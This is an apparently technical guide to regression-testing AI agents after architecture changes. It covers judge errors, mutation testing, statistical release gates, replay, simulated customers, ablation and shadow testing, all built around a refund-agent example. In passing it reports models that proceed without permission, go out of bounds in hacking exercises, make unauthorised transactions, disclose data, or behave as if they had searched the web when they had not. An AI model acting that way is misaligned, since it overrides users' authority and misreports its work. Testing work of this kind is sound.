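| Tests used | Harmful edits missed | Harmless edits rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome tests only | 20% | 13% |
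| Outcome, trace and negative tests | 11% | 8% |

The fuller suite missed about half as many regressions and raised fewer false alarms. In a separate comparison, leaving out the negative tests increased the loss on old tasks from 7.3 to 11.4 points.

Skills generalised badly when they were controlled by tests that demand the exact old answer. They passed 97.2% of the checks on inputs the system had seen but only 71.0% on reworded versions it had not. With the full system, they passed 96.1% and 90.3%. This supports using both flexible checks and a held-out set, because results on the familiar inputs alone would have favoured the worse method.

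The tests also went stale as the work changed. A suite that nobody updated covered 71% of the old tasks, compared with 86% when the system renewed its tests every 50 rounds. But the system has to renew tests separately from the change under review. Of the repaired versions that entered use, 9% caused a regression when the tests stayed fixed during the repairs, compared with 24% when the system wrote new tests to suit the candidate. A developer who merges the shop's tools and rewrites the tests in the same sitting runs a similar risk. Also running the rewritten behaviour tests on the old version would reveal some of the mistakes.

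Tests based on past behavior can also preserve old errors. When Yi and colleagues recorded faulty outputs as correct, the suite blocked 31% of the proper fixes. Removing tests that contradicted a known correct answer reduced this to 8%, but this only works when someone knows the correct answer.

The system tests one skill at a time, but moving a rule out of the prompt affects several parts together. When two skills that shared a helper changed at once, an added joint test caught 71% of the regressions that the separate suites had missed. With groups of five skills, it caught 52%. The system also did poorly on irreversible actions, where its F1 score was 0.61, compared with 0.90 on the 600 edits. F1 combines missed regressions and false alarms, and a perfect test scores 1. A refund is hard to reverse, so the shop needs a simulated payment system that it can inspect and reset.

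### Code or a language model as grader

Code can check whether the shop paid 260 euros, which card received the money, and whether the approval came first. These checks give the same result every time and cost almost nothing to run, but they are unreliable for interpreting language. For example, a search for the word "refunded" would flag "we have not refunded you yet". To check things such as whether the agent promised money too early, teams use a language model as judge and give it a list of specific questions about the trace.

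Judges make errors that matter for agents in particular:

- *BabelJudge* (2026) describes judges that fail to notice a call to a tool that does not exist, or wrong values in a call. They can also favour a run because of its length or its position in the comparison.
- *OmniStepBench* (2026) lists 143 positive scores that the evidence did not support. Judges often mistook plausible text for completed work, for instance when an agent wrote something that only looked like a tool call.
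- In CXBench's development runs, about 30% of the runs that the judge passed were failures according to the expert, while only 5% of those it failed were acceptable.

A judge's errors can also differ between the old and the new version of an agent, which is worse for a comparison than a constant error. Let p be the share of runs that are truly correct, a the share of correct runs that the judge accepts, and b the share of incorrect runs that it accepts. Then:

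judged pass rate = a·p + b·(1 − p)

Suppose the shop's agent is right in 90% of cases both before and after a sub-agent takes over refunds, and the judge accepts 20% of wrong runs (b) from both versions. The judge accepts 95% of the old version's correct runs but only 85% of the new version's, because it has no access to the approval check inside the sub-agent's session. The judged pass rate then falls from 87.5% to 78.5%, although the agent is as accurate as before.

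Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found that the judge's errors differed detectably between two versions of a coding agent in 32 of 60 comparisons. Eight times, the judge's scores alone indicated an improvement that running the code could not confirm. On a customer-service benchmark, one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's own scoring ignores. Correcting the new version's scores with error rates measured on the old version raised the error of the coding comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points. People therefore have to check a sample of current runs from both versions.

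That sample should show what the judge misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that much research instead reports how well judges agree with human preferences. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tests judges more directly by inserting known faults into some runs and leaving others clean, so that any flag on a clean run is a false alarm. The shop could delete the approval step from fifty traces, mix them with fifty intact ones, and count the deletions the judge misses and the false alarms it raises. Combining votes from different models helps a little. In the audit by Yi and colleagues, a single judge missed 14% to 16% of harmful edits and a mixed panel of five missed 11%.

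### Breaking the agent on purpose

A suite that passes may be testing very little. One way to find out is to measure coverage, the share of the agent that the tests exercise. Bhardwaj proposes five measures: the tools called, the decision paths taken, the distinct states reached, the extreme parameter values tried and the models tested. Nobody knows how many paths an agent could take, so Bhardwaj borrows an estimate that ecologists use for unseen species:

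estimated paths ≈ d + f₁² / (2f₂)

Here d is the number of different paths seen, f₁ is the number seen exactly once, and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If the shop's tests produce 40 different paths, with 12 seen once and 6 seen twice, the estimated total is 52 paths and coverage is about 77%.

An architecture change can alter test coverage even when the tests stay the same. Suppose an agent has three refund-related tools and the tests call only the one that issues refunds. Tool coverage for that group is 33%. If the three tools are merged into one, coverage rises to 100%, although the tests still exercise only refunds. Coverage also shows only that a test reached a part of the agent, not that it would detect a fault there.

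Mutation testing examines that directly. The team makes a copy of the agent with one deliberate fault, called a mutant, and runs the suite on it. Bhardwaj's mutations include deleting an instruction, removing a tool, giving a tool a misleading description and cutting off part of the context. The suite catches a mutant if the verdict changes, the pass rate shifts significantly or the traces differ statistically. The last condition is very sensitive. In Bhardwaj's experiments, a test on trace features detected shifts in behaviour 86% of the time while the pass rate stayed at 100%. Traces are supposed to change after a refactor, so the shop would learn little from a difference in traces alone.

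Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, focused on how agents connect. They created 1,084 mutants of ten multi-agent systems by cutting or redirecting handoffs, swapping tools, lifting restrictions and removing instructions. In one airline system, they cut the link from the first agent to the one that answers general questions. Most other requests still work, so a test of seat bookings would not detect the change. The researchers ran each test three times on the original and the mutant and used the majority result.

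The best of three ordinary suites, a short set of developer checks, caught 71.7% of the mutants when judged by their effect on tool use and handoffs, but only 55.9% when judged by forbidden tool calls. The ordinary suites were worst at detecting a deleted restriction, which they caught in 19% to 28% of cases. In those mutants the tool remained unusable for another reason, so the deletion removed a safeguard but did not yet lead to a harmful action. A suite with one test for every agent, permitted tool, forbidden tool and handoff caught every mutant, partly because the tests and the mutants came from the same map of the system. The result still suggests that writing one test for each thing an agent must not do would be an easy improvement.

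The shop can start with five mutants:

- the system prompt without the approval sentence
- the refund skill without its description
- the refund tool without its check
- an orchestrator that still has the refund tool after delegation
- a handoff without the instruction not to pay

The mutants should be created again after each architecture change, because a test that names a tool that no longer exists will stop catching the mutant it used to catch. A surviving mutant does not always mean the test suite is bad. The tests may still pass after someone deletes the approval sentence because they never reach a refund above 200 euros, because the tool's own check blocked the payment, or because the model asks a supervisor without being told to. The traces show which of these happened, and only the first calls for a new test case.

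## How many runs are enough, and what should the decision rule be?

A team that runs each test once before a change and once after it compares two noisy scores. A single pass on a test case rules out only success rates below 5% for that case, at the usual 95% confidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that reported scores to three decimal places although nobody had repeated a run. How many runs a team needs depends mostly on how large a loss it wants to rule out and how much its results vary by chance.

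### Counting flips

If both versions run on the same cases, the useful information is in the cases whose results change. Let b be the number of cases that go from pass to fail, c the number that go from fail to pass, and n the total number of cases. The pass rate changes by (c − b)/n, so it can hold steady or rise even when many cases break. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an example in which 104 banking tasks were run repeatedly before and after a model was fine-tuned. The average pass rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but the pass rate fell on 28 of the tasks.

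*AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that improves an agent automatically and bases each release decision on flips, which are cases that pass with one version and fail with the other. In each round, the system runs the current version on a development set, groups the failures by symptom, and produces one candidate with changes to the prompt, code or tools. It then compares the two versions case by case. Zhang treats pass-to-fail flips as the main risk and expects the fixes to be mostly for the symptoms that the candidate was supposed to address, but sets no general threshold.

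On StableToolBench, a benchmark of tool use, the gate accepted eight of eleven candidates, each of which broke between two and five cases. It rejected one that fixed 42 cases but broke 28, or 4.0% of those that had passed, even though this candidate would have raised the average. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, Zhang also ran the system without the gate:

| | With the gate | Without the gate |
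|---|---|---|
| Success on unseen test tasks | 34.2% | 35.0% |
| Development cases broken, in total | 18 | 95 |
| Pass-to-fail rate | 3.1% | 14.8% |
| Releases over the regression limit | 0 | 4 |

The gate prevented regressions on the development set but did not improve results on new tasks. The result in the last row is nearly true by definition, because the gate checks for the same regressions that make a release count as bad. The agent with the gate passed 78.5% of the development cases, more than twice its rate on unseen tasks, so it had adapted heavily to the cases that the gate used. The experiment doesn't show how many working cases the gate would protect outside that set.

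Zhang doesn't report rerunning an unchanged version, so some of these flips may be chance. When Liu and Han reran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in an unchanged harness on 445 coding tasks, 6% to 8% of the results flipped, roughly half in each direction. About 4% of the passing tasks therefore failed the second time, the same failure rate that led Zhang's gate to reject the candidate above. A team that used 4% as its limit on those tasks would often reject the version it already runs.

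Measuring the noise in an agent's score requires rerunning the current version, because a textbook formula can misstate it. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports two sessions of a small coding agent, each with four runs on the same 128 tasks. The agent solved 103 of 512 attempts in one session and 97 in the other. It never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so its results varied on only the other 35. A session's score had a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points, while the binomial formula, which gives every task the same chance of success, predicts 1.75.

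Rerunning the cases that broke is a sensible next step, but some will pass this time only because their first failure was bad luck. The team should rerun them on both versions and judge them by the new runs alone.

### Showing that a loss is small enough

Suppose the shop merges its refund sub-agent back into the main agent and runs 200 test conversations once on each version. Fourteen go from pass to fail and twelve from fail to pass, so the pass rate falls by 1 percentage point. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired pass/fail results, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if flips were equally likely in both directions. Here that probability is about 85%, so the split is not surprising.

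A gate that blocks only statistically significant losses would release this change. Running fewer cases makes such a gate easier to pass, because a smaller test is less likely to detect harm. Two runs on Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks disagreed on about six. Even if the same run had done better on all six, the difference would have been barely significant, and a test of this size would miss a true difference of 13 points about half the time.

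A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The team first chooses a margin m, the largest loss it is willing to accept. The new version passes only if the data rule out a larger loss:

- d = (c − b)/n
- SE = √( ((b + c)/n − d²) / n )
- L = d − 1.645 × SE
- approve if L > −m

SE is the standard error of the change d, and L is the one-sided 95% lower bound on d. If the true loss is as large as the margin, the architecture change passes the gate at most about 5% of the time.

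In the example, d is −0.01 and SE is 0.0255, so L is −0.052. The data are compatible with a loss of 5.2 points, so the change fails a gate with a 5-point margin. If the shop had run 400 conversations with the same flip rates, 28 would have broken and 24 would have recovered. The estimated loss would still be 1 point, but L would be −0.040 and the change would pass.

The formula is an approximation that fails when flips are very rare. With no flips, SE is zero, so the bound implies complete certainty. Newcombe's interval, which Liu and Han use to compare single runs, is safer in such cases.

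The next table shows how often a change passes this gate when the margin is 5 points and 13% of cases flip, as they do here.

| True change in pass rate | 200 cases | 400 cases | 800 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 87% | 99% |
| −1 point | 47% | 72% | 93% |
| −3 points | 19% | 30% | 47% |
| −5 points | 5% | 5% | 5% |

With 200 cases, the gate holds back more than a third of harmless changes. Reducing the noise helps as much as adding cases. If only 6.5% of cases flipped, 200 cases would work as well as 400 do now.

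Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. To approve a harmless change 80% of the time, the shop needs about 320 cases with a margin of 5 points and about 2,000 with a margin of 2. The number of benchmark runs needed to detect an agent's improvement grows in the same way as the improvement gets smaller. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs of the benchmark, and a 1-point gain about 36.

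The margin should depend on how much harm the extra failures would do, which statistics can't determine. If the shop's agent handles 1,000 conversations a week, a margin of 5 percentage points allows up to 50 more mishandled conversations each week. That may be tolerable if the mistake is forgetting to mention the returns address, but not if it is paying the wrong customer.

### More cases or more runs of the same cases

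If the shop has only 200 test conversations, it could run each of them twice. Milletarì and Kundu give the formula for what this achieves. With M tasks and N runs of each, the average pass rate has the variance

(τ² + w/N) / M

where τ² is how much the true success rate varies between tasks, and w is the average variance between runs of the same task. Extra runs reduce only w/N. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, almost three times too small.

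The same reasoning applies to the difference between two versions, except that τ² now measures how much the true effect of the change varies between tasks. If all 26 flips in the shop's test are due to chance, running 200 conversations twice is as good as running 400 once, and the bound improves to about −4.0. If instead the new version always fails the 14 conversations it broke and always passes the 12 it fixed, a second run would repeat the first, and the bound for future customers would stay at −5.2. Comparing the flips with those from a rerun of the old version indicates which case is closer to the truth.

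More runs also can't correct an unrepresentative set of cases. If 180 of the 200 conversations are about delivery times, running each one ten times mostly gives a more precise estimate of how well the agent handles that topic.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) runs each task five times and first discards runs that failed for infrastructure reasons, such as exhausted credit or a crashed sandbox. This is reasonable, but a team should check whether the new version loses more runs this way than the old one, because the change itself can cause such failures, for example when a design with three sub-agents overloads the sandbox.

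### AgentAssay's three verdicts

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay has a third verdict besides pass and fail, "inconclusive", which keeps a gate from treating weak evidence as a pass. To check a version against a required success rate, the framework computes a confidence interval for its true rate. The version passes if the whole interval is at or above the requirement and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. If the requirement is 85% and the observed rate is 90%, the result is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs, but 200 runs are enough to pass.

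To compare two versions, AgentAssay uses these rules:

- **Fail:** the drop is statistically significant and at least as large as the margin δ.
- **Pass:** there is no significant drop, and the test had enough power (chance of detecting a real drop) to find one of size δ.
- **Inconclusive:** everything else.

The power condition prevents a change from passing because the team tested too little. The shop's 200 conversations would detect a true 5-point drop only about 62% of the time, so the verdict would be inconclusive, as it is under the non-inferiority test. Under the fail rule, a true drop of exactly δ also leads to an inconclusive verdict about half the time, however many runs the team does, because the measured drop is smaller than δ in about half of tests. AgentAssay leaves inconclusive cases to a person.

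Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in one scenario takes about 100 runs. For 50 scenarios at 5 to 15 dollars a run, one check would cost 25,000 to 75,000 dollars. But 100 runs are enough only if the old version's success rate is already known exactly. If the team has to measure both versions, Bhardwaj's formula for two versions applies:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / δ²

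The two constants correspond to a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power. For a drop from 90% to 80%, n is about 214 runs of each version. Reusing stored runs of the old version can halve the number of new runs needed, provided the model behind the agent has not changed since those runs were recorded.

The shop can't practically run every kind of conversation 428 times. It can pool many different conversations for the overall comparison and repeat many times only the few scenarios that matter most, such as a refund just above 200 euros.

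### Stopping early

AgentAssay saves runs with a sequential test, which checks the results after every run and stops once there is enough evidence. Suppose the test has to distinguish a success rate of 90% from one of 80%. Each failure adds 0.693 to a running total and each pass subtracts 0.118. The test accepts the version if the total falls to −2.25 and rejects it if the total rises to 2.89. A version is therefore accepted if it passes its first 20 runs, or rejected if it fails its first five. Bhardwaj's formulas give an average of about 54 runs if the true rate is 90% or 80%. (Bhardwaj's example gives 34 for 80%, which doesn't follow from the formula.) The average is highest, about 80 runs, when the true rate is around 85%.

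In Bhardwaj's experiments, the sequential test needed 22 runs instead of 100. That reduction is close to the best possible because every run passed, so the test stopped at the same early point each time. An agent that sometimes fails would need more runs. The tasks were also short, averaging about 110 to 560 tokens per run, depending on the model.

Bhardwaj also reports a 100% saving for the full system, which reuses stored traces instead of running the agent. This is possible for checks such as measuring test coverage, but not for a release decision, because a new version has no stored traces. Bhardwaj notes that a regression test needs new runs of that version.

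Stopping an ordinary test at the first significant result raises its error rate. With five checks along the way, a 5% error rate rises to about 14%. The shop would have this problem if it ran 200 conversations, found the result inconclusive and then added 200 more. To avoid it, the shop can plan on two checks from the start and replace 1.645 with 1.96 in the formula for both checks. With 400 conversations, the bound is then −4.5, and the change still passes.

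*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values, a measure of evidence that controls the false-alarm rate no matter when testers stop or how they choose the next case. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach and stops once the estimate is precise enough. It requires the tasks to run in random order and the model to stay the same during the test. If the shop's simple questions ran first and the refunds last, stopping early would leave the refunds untested.

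### Fingerprints of behaviour

A pass/fail result reduces a long trace to one bit. Bhardwaj's behavioural fingerprint keeps more information by turning each trace into 14 numbers, including how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was and what it cost. Hotelling's T² test then checks whether the average fingerprints of two versions differ. Bhardwaj reports a detection rate of 86% for this method and 0% for pass/fail testing.

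That comparison does not show that fingerprints are better than pass/fail testing at finding regressions. Every run passed, so pass/fail testing had no failures to detect, and Bhardwaj left testing with injected regressions to later work. Without known harmful and harmless changes to compare, nobody can tell how many of the detected differences mattered.

The fingerprint changes when an agent starts checking with a supervisor before paying and also when it stops, so a gate shouldn't block a release because of a changed fingerprint. A change can still help a team decide which traces to read first. An unchanged fingerprint can't justify a release either, since one unapproved payment in 200 conversations hardly moves an average.

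### Failures that should almost never happen

Suppose the new version makes no unapproved payment in 300 test runs. If its true rate of such payments is r, the chance of seeing none is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 1%, so the test rules out only rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. The "rule of three" approximates this upper limit as 3/n after n runs without a failure. If the shop pays 2,000 refunds a year that are above 200 euros, a 1% rate means 20 unapproved payments a year. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real conversations, so it doesn't apply to 300 repetitions of one conversation.

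Comparing versions doesn't help much with such rare events. If the old version made no unapproved payments in 300 runs and the new one made two, the difference is far from statistically significant. Severe failures therefore need a separate rule. A single one should stop the release until someone has read the trace and found the cause.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) requires three to five runs of each case, and cases about safety, authority or when to abstain must pass every time. For a single case this is weak evidence, because five clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The evidence is stronger across many cases. With 60 safety cases and five runs of each, an agent that fails 1% of runs has only a 5% chance of passing them all, while one that fails 0.1% has a 74% chance.

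This rule is based on pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. With a success rate of p, pass^k is pᵏ, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time succeeds in all eight of eight attempts only 43% of the time. This is useful for the shop because eight customers may report the same broken coffee machine, and each should get the same treatment.

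Raising a task's measured success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. Milletarì and Kundu recommend instead computing the share of all possible groups of k recorded runs in which every run passed. If 18 of 20 runs passed, this gives 35% for k = 8, compared with 43% from raising 90% to the eighth power. They also advise computing pass^k for each task before averaging. An agent that always succeeds at one task and succeeds 80% of the time at another has an average pass^8 of 58%, but averaging the success rates first would give 43%.

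A change can raise pass^k and still make the agent worse for some customers. Suppose the old version succeeds 90% of the time at each of ten kinds of request, while the new one always succeeds at nine and always fails at the tenth. The average success rate stays at 90% and pass^8 rises from 43% to 90%, but customers with the tenth kind of request no longer get help.

### Several measures at once

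A gate usually checks several things, such as correct refunds, unnecessary refusals and cost. If it blocks a release whenever any of ten independent measures shows a significant loss at the 5% level, it stops about 40% of harmless changes. AgentAssay corrects for this with Holm's method. The smallest of ten p-values must be below 0.05/10 to count as significant, the next below 0.05/9, and so on.

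*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) explains that the decision to ship needs no correction for multiple tests when every measure has to pass a non-inferiority test. A version that handles refunds worse than the margin allows can ship only if the refund test wrongly passes it, and the chance of that stays at 5% however many other tests there are. A decision to abort an experiment because one measure looks bad does need the correction.

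Requiring more measures makes it harder for a harmless change to pass. With 400 cases, a harmless change passes on one measure 87% of the time, but on all of ten independent measures only about 25% of the time. With 800 cases, it passes on all ten about 89% of the time. A team can therefore run more cases or require fewer measures.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) gives a rule for changes meant to improve something. At least one success measure must be significantly better, and all protective measures must be non-inferior. For the shop, this might mean that merging the sub-agent must reduce the cost per conversation without making refunds or refusals worse.

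A team can test the whole gate by giving it two identical versions. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, did this with the logs of a business-analysis agent that had 1,136 users. They randomly split the users in half 4,000 times and compared the halves on seven measures. A test that treated each turn of a conversation as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits, because a few heavy users could shift a rate. After they grouped the data by user and set the thresholds from half of the splits, the false-alarm rate on the remaining splits was 4.5%.

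They then inserted known defects to see what the corrected gate could still detect. It caught a 3.2-point rise in failed turns 80% of the time. To be caught as often, a rise in users having to repeat a request had to reach 18.1 points, and a rise in response time had to reach 46%. Without such a test, a team might assume that its gate covers all seven measures equally well.

### Small losses that add up

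A non-inferiority gate accepts small losses by design, and these can add up over successive releases, so it is especially important to compare each candidate with a fixed reference version as well as with its predecessor. A larger test makes this gradual decline more likely because small losses pass more often. With a margin of 5 points, a 1-point loss passes 72% of the time with 400 cases and 93% with 800.

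In the comparison with the reference, the 5-point margin applies to the total loss since that version. The reference should change only when a new version has proved significantly better. The shop also shouldn't choose a reference because it had the highest score in a single run, since that score probably includes some luck and would make later versions seem worse than they are.

The team has to rerun the reference alongside each candidate, preferably alternating between the two, instead of reusing its old score. The provider may have updated the model since then, and new test cases have no old results. If the provider is about to withdraw the model, the team should run the reference harness on the old and new models while both are available. Otherwise the first comparison after the switch will mix the new model's effect with losses that had built up in the harness.

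## How can a change be tried before users meet it?

The customers and the payment system in a test can be recorded, simulated or real. More realistic tests reveal more faults, but they cost more, and in the most realistic tests, mistakes harm real customers. It makes sense to start with recordings and let a change reach customers only after the cheaper tests have found no faults.

### Replaying a recorded run

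When an agent has done something wrong, running it again rarely reproduces the mistake. The model may choose different steps, and the order records may have changed. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that records a run and can later repeat chosen parts of it exactly. The paper calls each request to the model, use of a tool and choice of the next step a boundary. Chronicle saves the input and output each time a run crosses a boundary and numbers the crossings, so agent[1] is the first call to the model and agent[2] is the second.

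In one of their six test incidents, an agent took the order number for the refund amount. At the shop, it would pay 1,182 euros for order 1182. Suppose a developer then adds an upper limit to process_refund. Cut-point replay tests this fix on the recorded mistake:

1. The developer chooses which crossings run anew, in this case process_refund[1] and agent[2]. The rest come from the record.
2. At agent[1], Chronicle returns the recorded reply, including the request for 1,182 euros, without calling the model.
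3. At process_refund[1], the new code runs on that request, connected to a test copy of the payment system.
4. At agent[2], the model receives the tool's new response and writes a new reply.
5. An assertion checks that the tool refused the payment.

Chronicle also counts calls. The third call to a recorded boundary receives the third recorded output, and the replay stops with an error if the new version makes more or fewer calls than the old one. The count does not detect calls made in a different order. A call the developer forgot to mark as a boundary runs live, without any check.

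In each of the six incidents, a tool carried out an unsafe request, such as selling about $190,000 worth of shares when the customer had asked to sell about $1,000 worth. Cut-point tests rejected the faulty tool and accepted both the repaired tool and a harmless edit every time. A baseline that took every output from the record rejected all three versions, because the tool's code never ran. These results show that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how many faults it would find in practice. The tests used scripted replies instead of a model, each agent had only three steps, and Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and assertions together.

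They also introduced 192 small faults into the repaired tools. The tests caught 51, including every fault that let the recorded unsafe action through. Another 110 didn't change how the tools handled the one recorded input, so no test built from that recording could have caught them. For example, a refund limit mistyped as 1,000 euros instead of 200 would pass a test based on a payment of 1,182 euros, which exceeds both limits.

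Replay handles most architecture changes badly because they alter what the model reads or which calls the agent makes. Suppose the shop moves its approval rule from the prompt into a skill and replays the model's recorded replies. The model wrote those replies with the rule in its prompt, so they can't show how the new version behaves, even if the number of calls matches. If the model runs live instead, it may load the skill or look up the order twice, and the record has no output for the extra call. A new sub-agent adds a loop of calls that nobody has recorded. The resulting error means that the team needs a new recording, not that the change did harm. Replay therefore suits a repair inside a tool much better than a new sub-agent. Its inputs come from a real run, which is an advantage over the scripted responses that Kohl and colleagues use.

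*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a replay in which the tools return their recorded results while a new prompt or model runs live. A report compares each step and the final verdict with the original. Replaying a batch of 50 past investigations shows what share of the verdicts stay the same. This can test a prompt edit as long as the agent requests only results that are in the record.

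### Simulated customers

In a simulation, each version of the agent can take its own route through a task. The τ-bench family of customer-service benchmarks set the usual pattern. A second language model plays the customer from a script hidden from the agent, and the agent's tools read and change a test database. At the end, code compares the database with the expected final state. In τ²-bench, the successor, some simulated customers also have tools, such as one that changes a setting on their phone, and the agent has to talk them through using these tools. CXBench also checks the process the agent followed.

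This method suits all five of the usual architecture changes. It can reveal a skill that never loads, a handoff that fails to mention a missing approval, or a second refund for the same coffee machine. Each test requires a whole conversation between two models, so it takes far more compute than a replay.

A language model playing the customer is often too cooperative. It tends to answer every question, supply the order number on request and stick to one problem. A real customer may send a photo of the wrong product, ask about a late parcel halfway through, or insist that "your colleague already approved this". The shop can write such behaviour into the scripts and compare simulated conversations with real ones, for example by length and how many customers give up.

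The simulated supervisor needs the same care, because if every approval arrives immediately, the test never covers cases where the agent has to wait. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (a developer's report on how it tested a model) describes simulated hacking exercises that the UK AI Security Institute ran. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead (27%) when only automated messages came back. The shop should therefore include some supervisors who refuse and some who don't answer.

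### Real conversations with simulated tools

A team can test a change on past conversations from production instead of inventing customers. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI take a random sample of past conversations and remove identifying information. They cut each one off after a message from the user and have a new model write the next reply. A grader then estimates how often that model would misbehave after release. The researchers designed the method for new models, but a team could also use it to test a changed harness with the same model.

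The simulation was tested on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. In 13 cases, the rate of one kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts predicted 7. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulated rates were no more accurate on average than assuming nothing would change, partly because many rates hardly moved. Architecture changes will often have little effect too, so a simulation is mainly useful for finding the few that do harm.

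The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was underestimating, by a factor of 21, how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the source of such errors, the researchers simulated a model that was already in use and compared the result with its real record. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and production, not from changes in what users asked. The shop could run the same check on its current agent. If the simulated agent makes different refund decisions from the real one, the simulation is not ready for testing a new version.

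Agents that act need to be tested with simulated tools, because a new version with live tools could do the damage the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a trial with 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, in which another language model wrote the tools' responses. A judge saw a real and a simulated run side by side and had to pick the real one. At first, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the tool simulator had the original run, the project's files, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to outside services.

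When the architecture changes, the conversation up to the cut also contains the old version's tool calls. If the shop has merged its refund tools into resolve_order, the new agent reads a history with calls to process_refund and may copy them. If a rule has moved into a skill, the history includes neither the rule nor the step that loads it. The team has to convert these histories to the new format or start each test from the customer's first message. Williams and colleagues also warn that their results are not evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do, which include replacing custom tools with a command shell.

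Detecting rare failures requires very large samples. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. In its comparison of Astra with Sol on 54,218 simulated coding tasks, only 34 of Astra's runs were flagged for serious misbehaviour. At that rate, the shop's 1,000 conversations a week would most likely contain none.

### Changing one part at a time

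If a new version does worse, the team can look for the cause by ablation in any of the test settings. Ablation means removing or restoring one component while keeping everything else the same. For instance, moving the approval rule into a skill removes a sentence from the prompt and adds a skill description. The shop could test a version with the rule in both places. If that version does as well as the old one, the new description is probably harmless, and the loss comes from removing the sentence.

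OpenAI's system card contains an ablation of a text much like the shop's rule. It tells an agent when to get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. The company ran the same simulated office tasks with and without it:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without | GPT-5.6 Sol, with | GPT-6 Astra, without | GPT-6 Astra, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
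| Data disclosed | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| All harmful outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Removing the text would be a serious mistake with Sol but would matter much less with Astra. Even a single sentence can have a large effect. In the UK institute's exercises, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it.

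Removing one part at a time can miss safeguards that compensate for each other. Suppose the shop has the approval rule both in the prompt and in the refund tool's code. If the team deletes the rule from the prompt, the code still blocks unapproved payments, and if it deletes only the check in the code, there may still be none because the agent follows the prompt. The team has to test a version without both to see how much depends on them. Testing every combination of k components takes 2ᵏ versions, or 32 for five components, so a team has to choose the combinations that matter.

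The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, an outside evaluator of biological risks, describes tests of one model with different sets of safeguards. With all production safeguards on, the model refused every request in a test about evading biological screening. When the testers switched off the separate classifiers around an early variant, the model rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the classifiers. In a simulated payment system, the shop could likewise switch off the refund tool's check and see whether the agent still asks the supervisor.

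Ablation can also separate the effects of changes that ship together. OpenAI updated the harness of its coding agent when it launched GPT-6 Astra, and reports that the new model and harness together completed browser tasks 1.9 times as fast as before. Finding how much of this gain came from the harness would require running the new model in the old harness.

### Running in the shadow of the live agent

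In a shadow test, the new version processes a copy of each live request, but only the current version's replies reach the customer. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks* puts shadow tests at the top of a four-layer pyramid, above tests of single components, interactions and whole workflows. Shadow tests can reveal faults that appear only with real data and traffic, such as a failure to read an order record in an unexpected format. The main cost is a second set of model calls.

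An agent in a shadow test may look up orders, but the harness has to block anything that changes the outside world. Its run stops being comparable after the first blocked action. Suppose a supervisor has approved the 260-euro refund and both versions try to pay it. The current version succeeds and the harness blocks the shadow version. The harness then has to return something to the shadow agent:

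- After a refusal, the model may look for another route and offer store credit, which it would not have needed to do in production.
- After an invented success message, the next lookup shows an unpaid order, and the model may try to pay again.
- The current version's real result fits only if both versions made the same call.

Timing can make the two agents disagree even earlier. If the shadow agent looks up the order a few seconds after the current agent has paid, it finds a completed refund and correctly declines to pay. The conversation also stops matching the shadow agent's replies, because the customer answers the current agent. For example, if only the shadow agent asks for a photo, the customer doesn't send one.

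The shop can therefore compare the two versions up to and including the first action that the harness blocks. The comparison shows whether the new version loaded the refund skill and whether it first tried to request approval or to pay, but not whether it would have made a second payment ten minutes later. The team can restart the shadow agent at each new customer message with the real conversation so far, but that history again contains the old version's calls.

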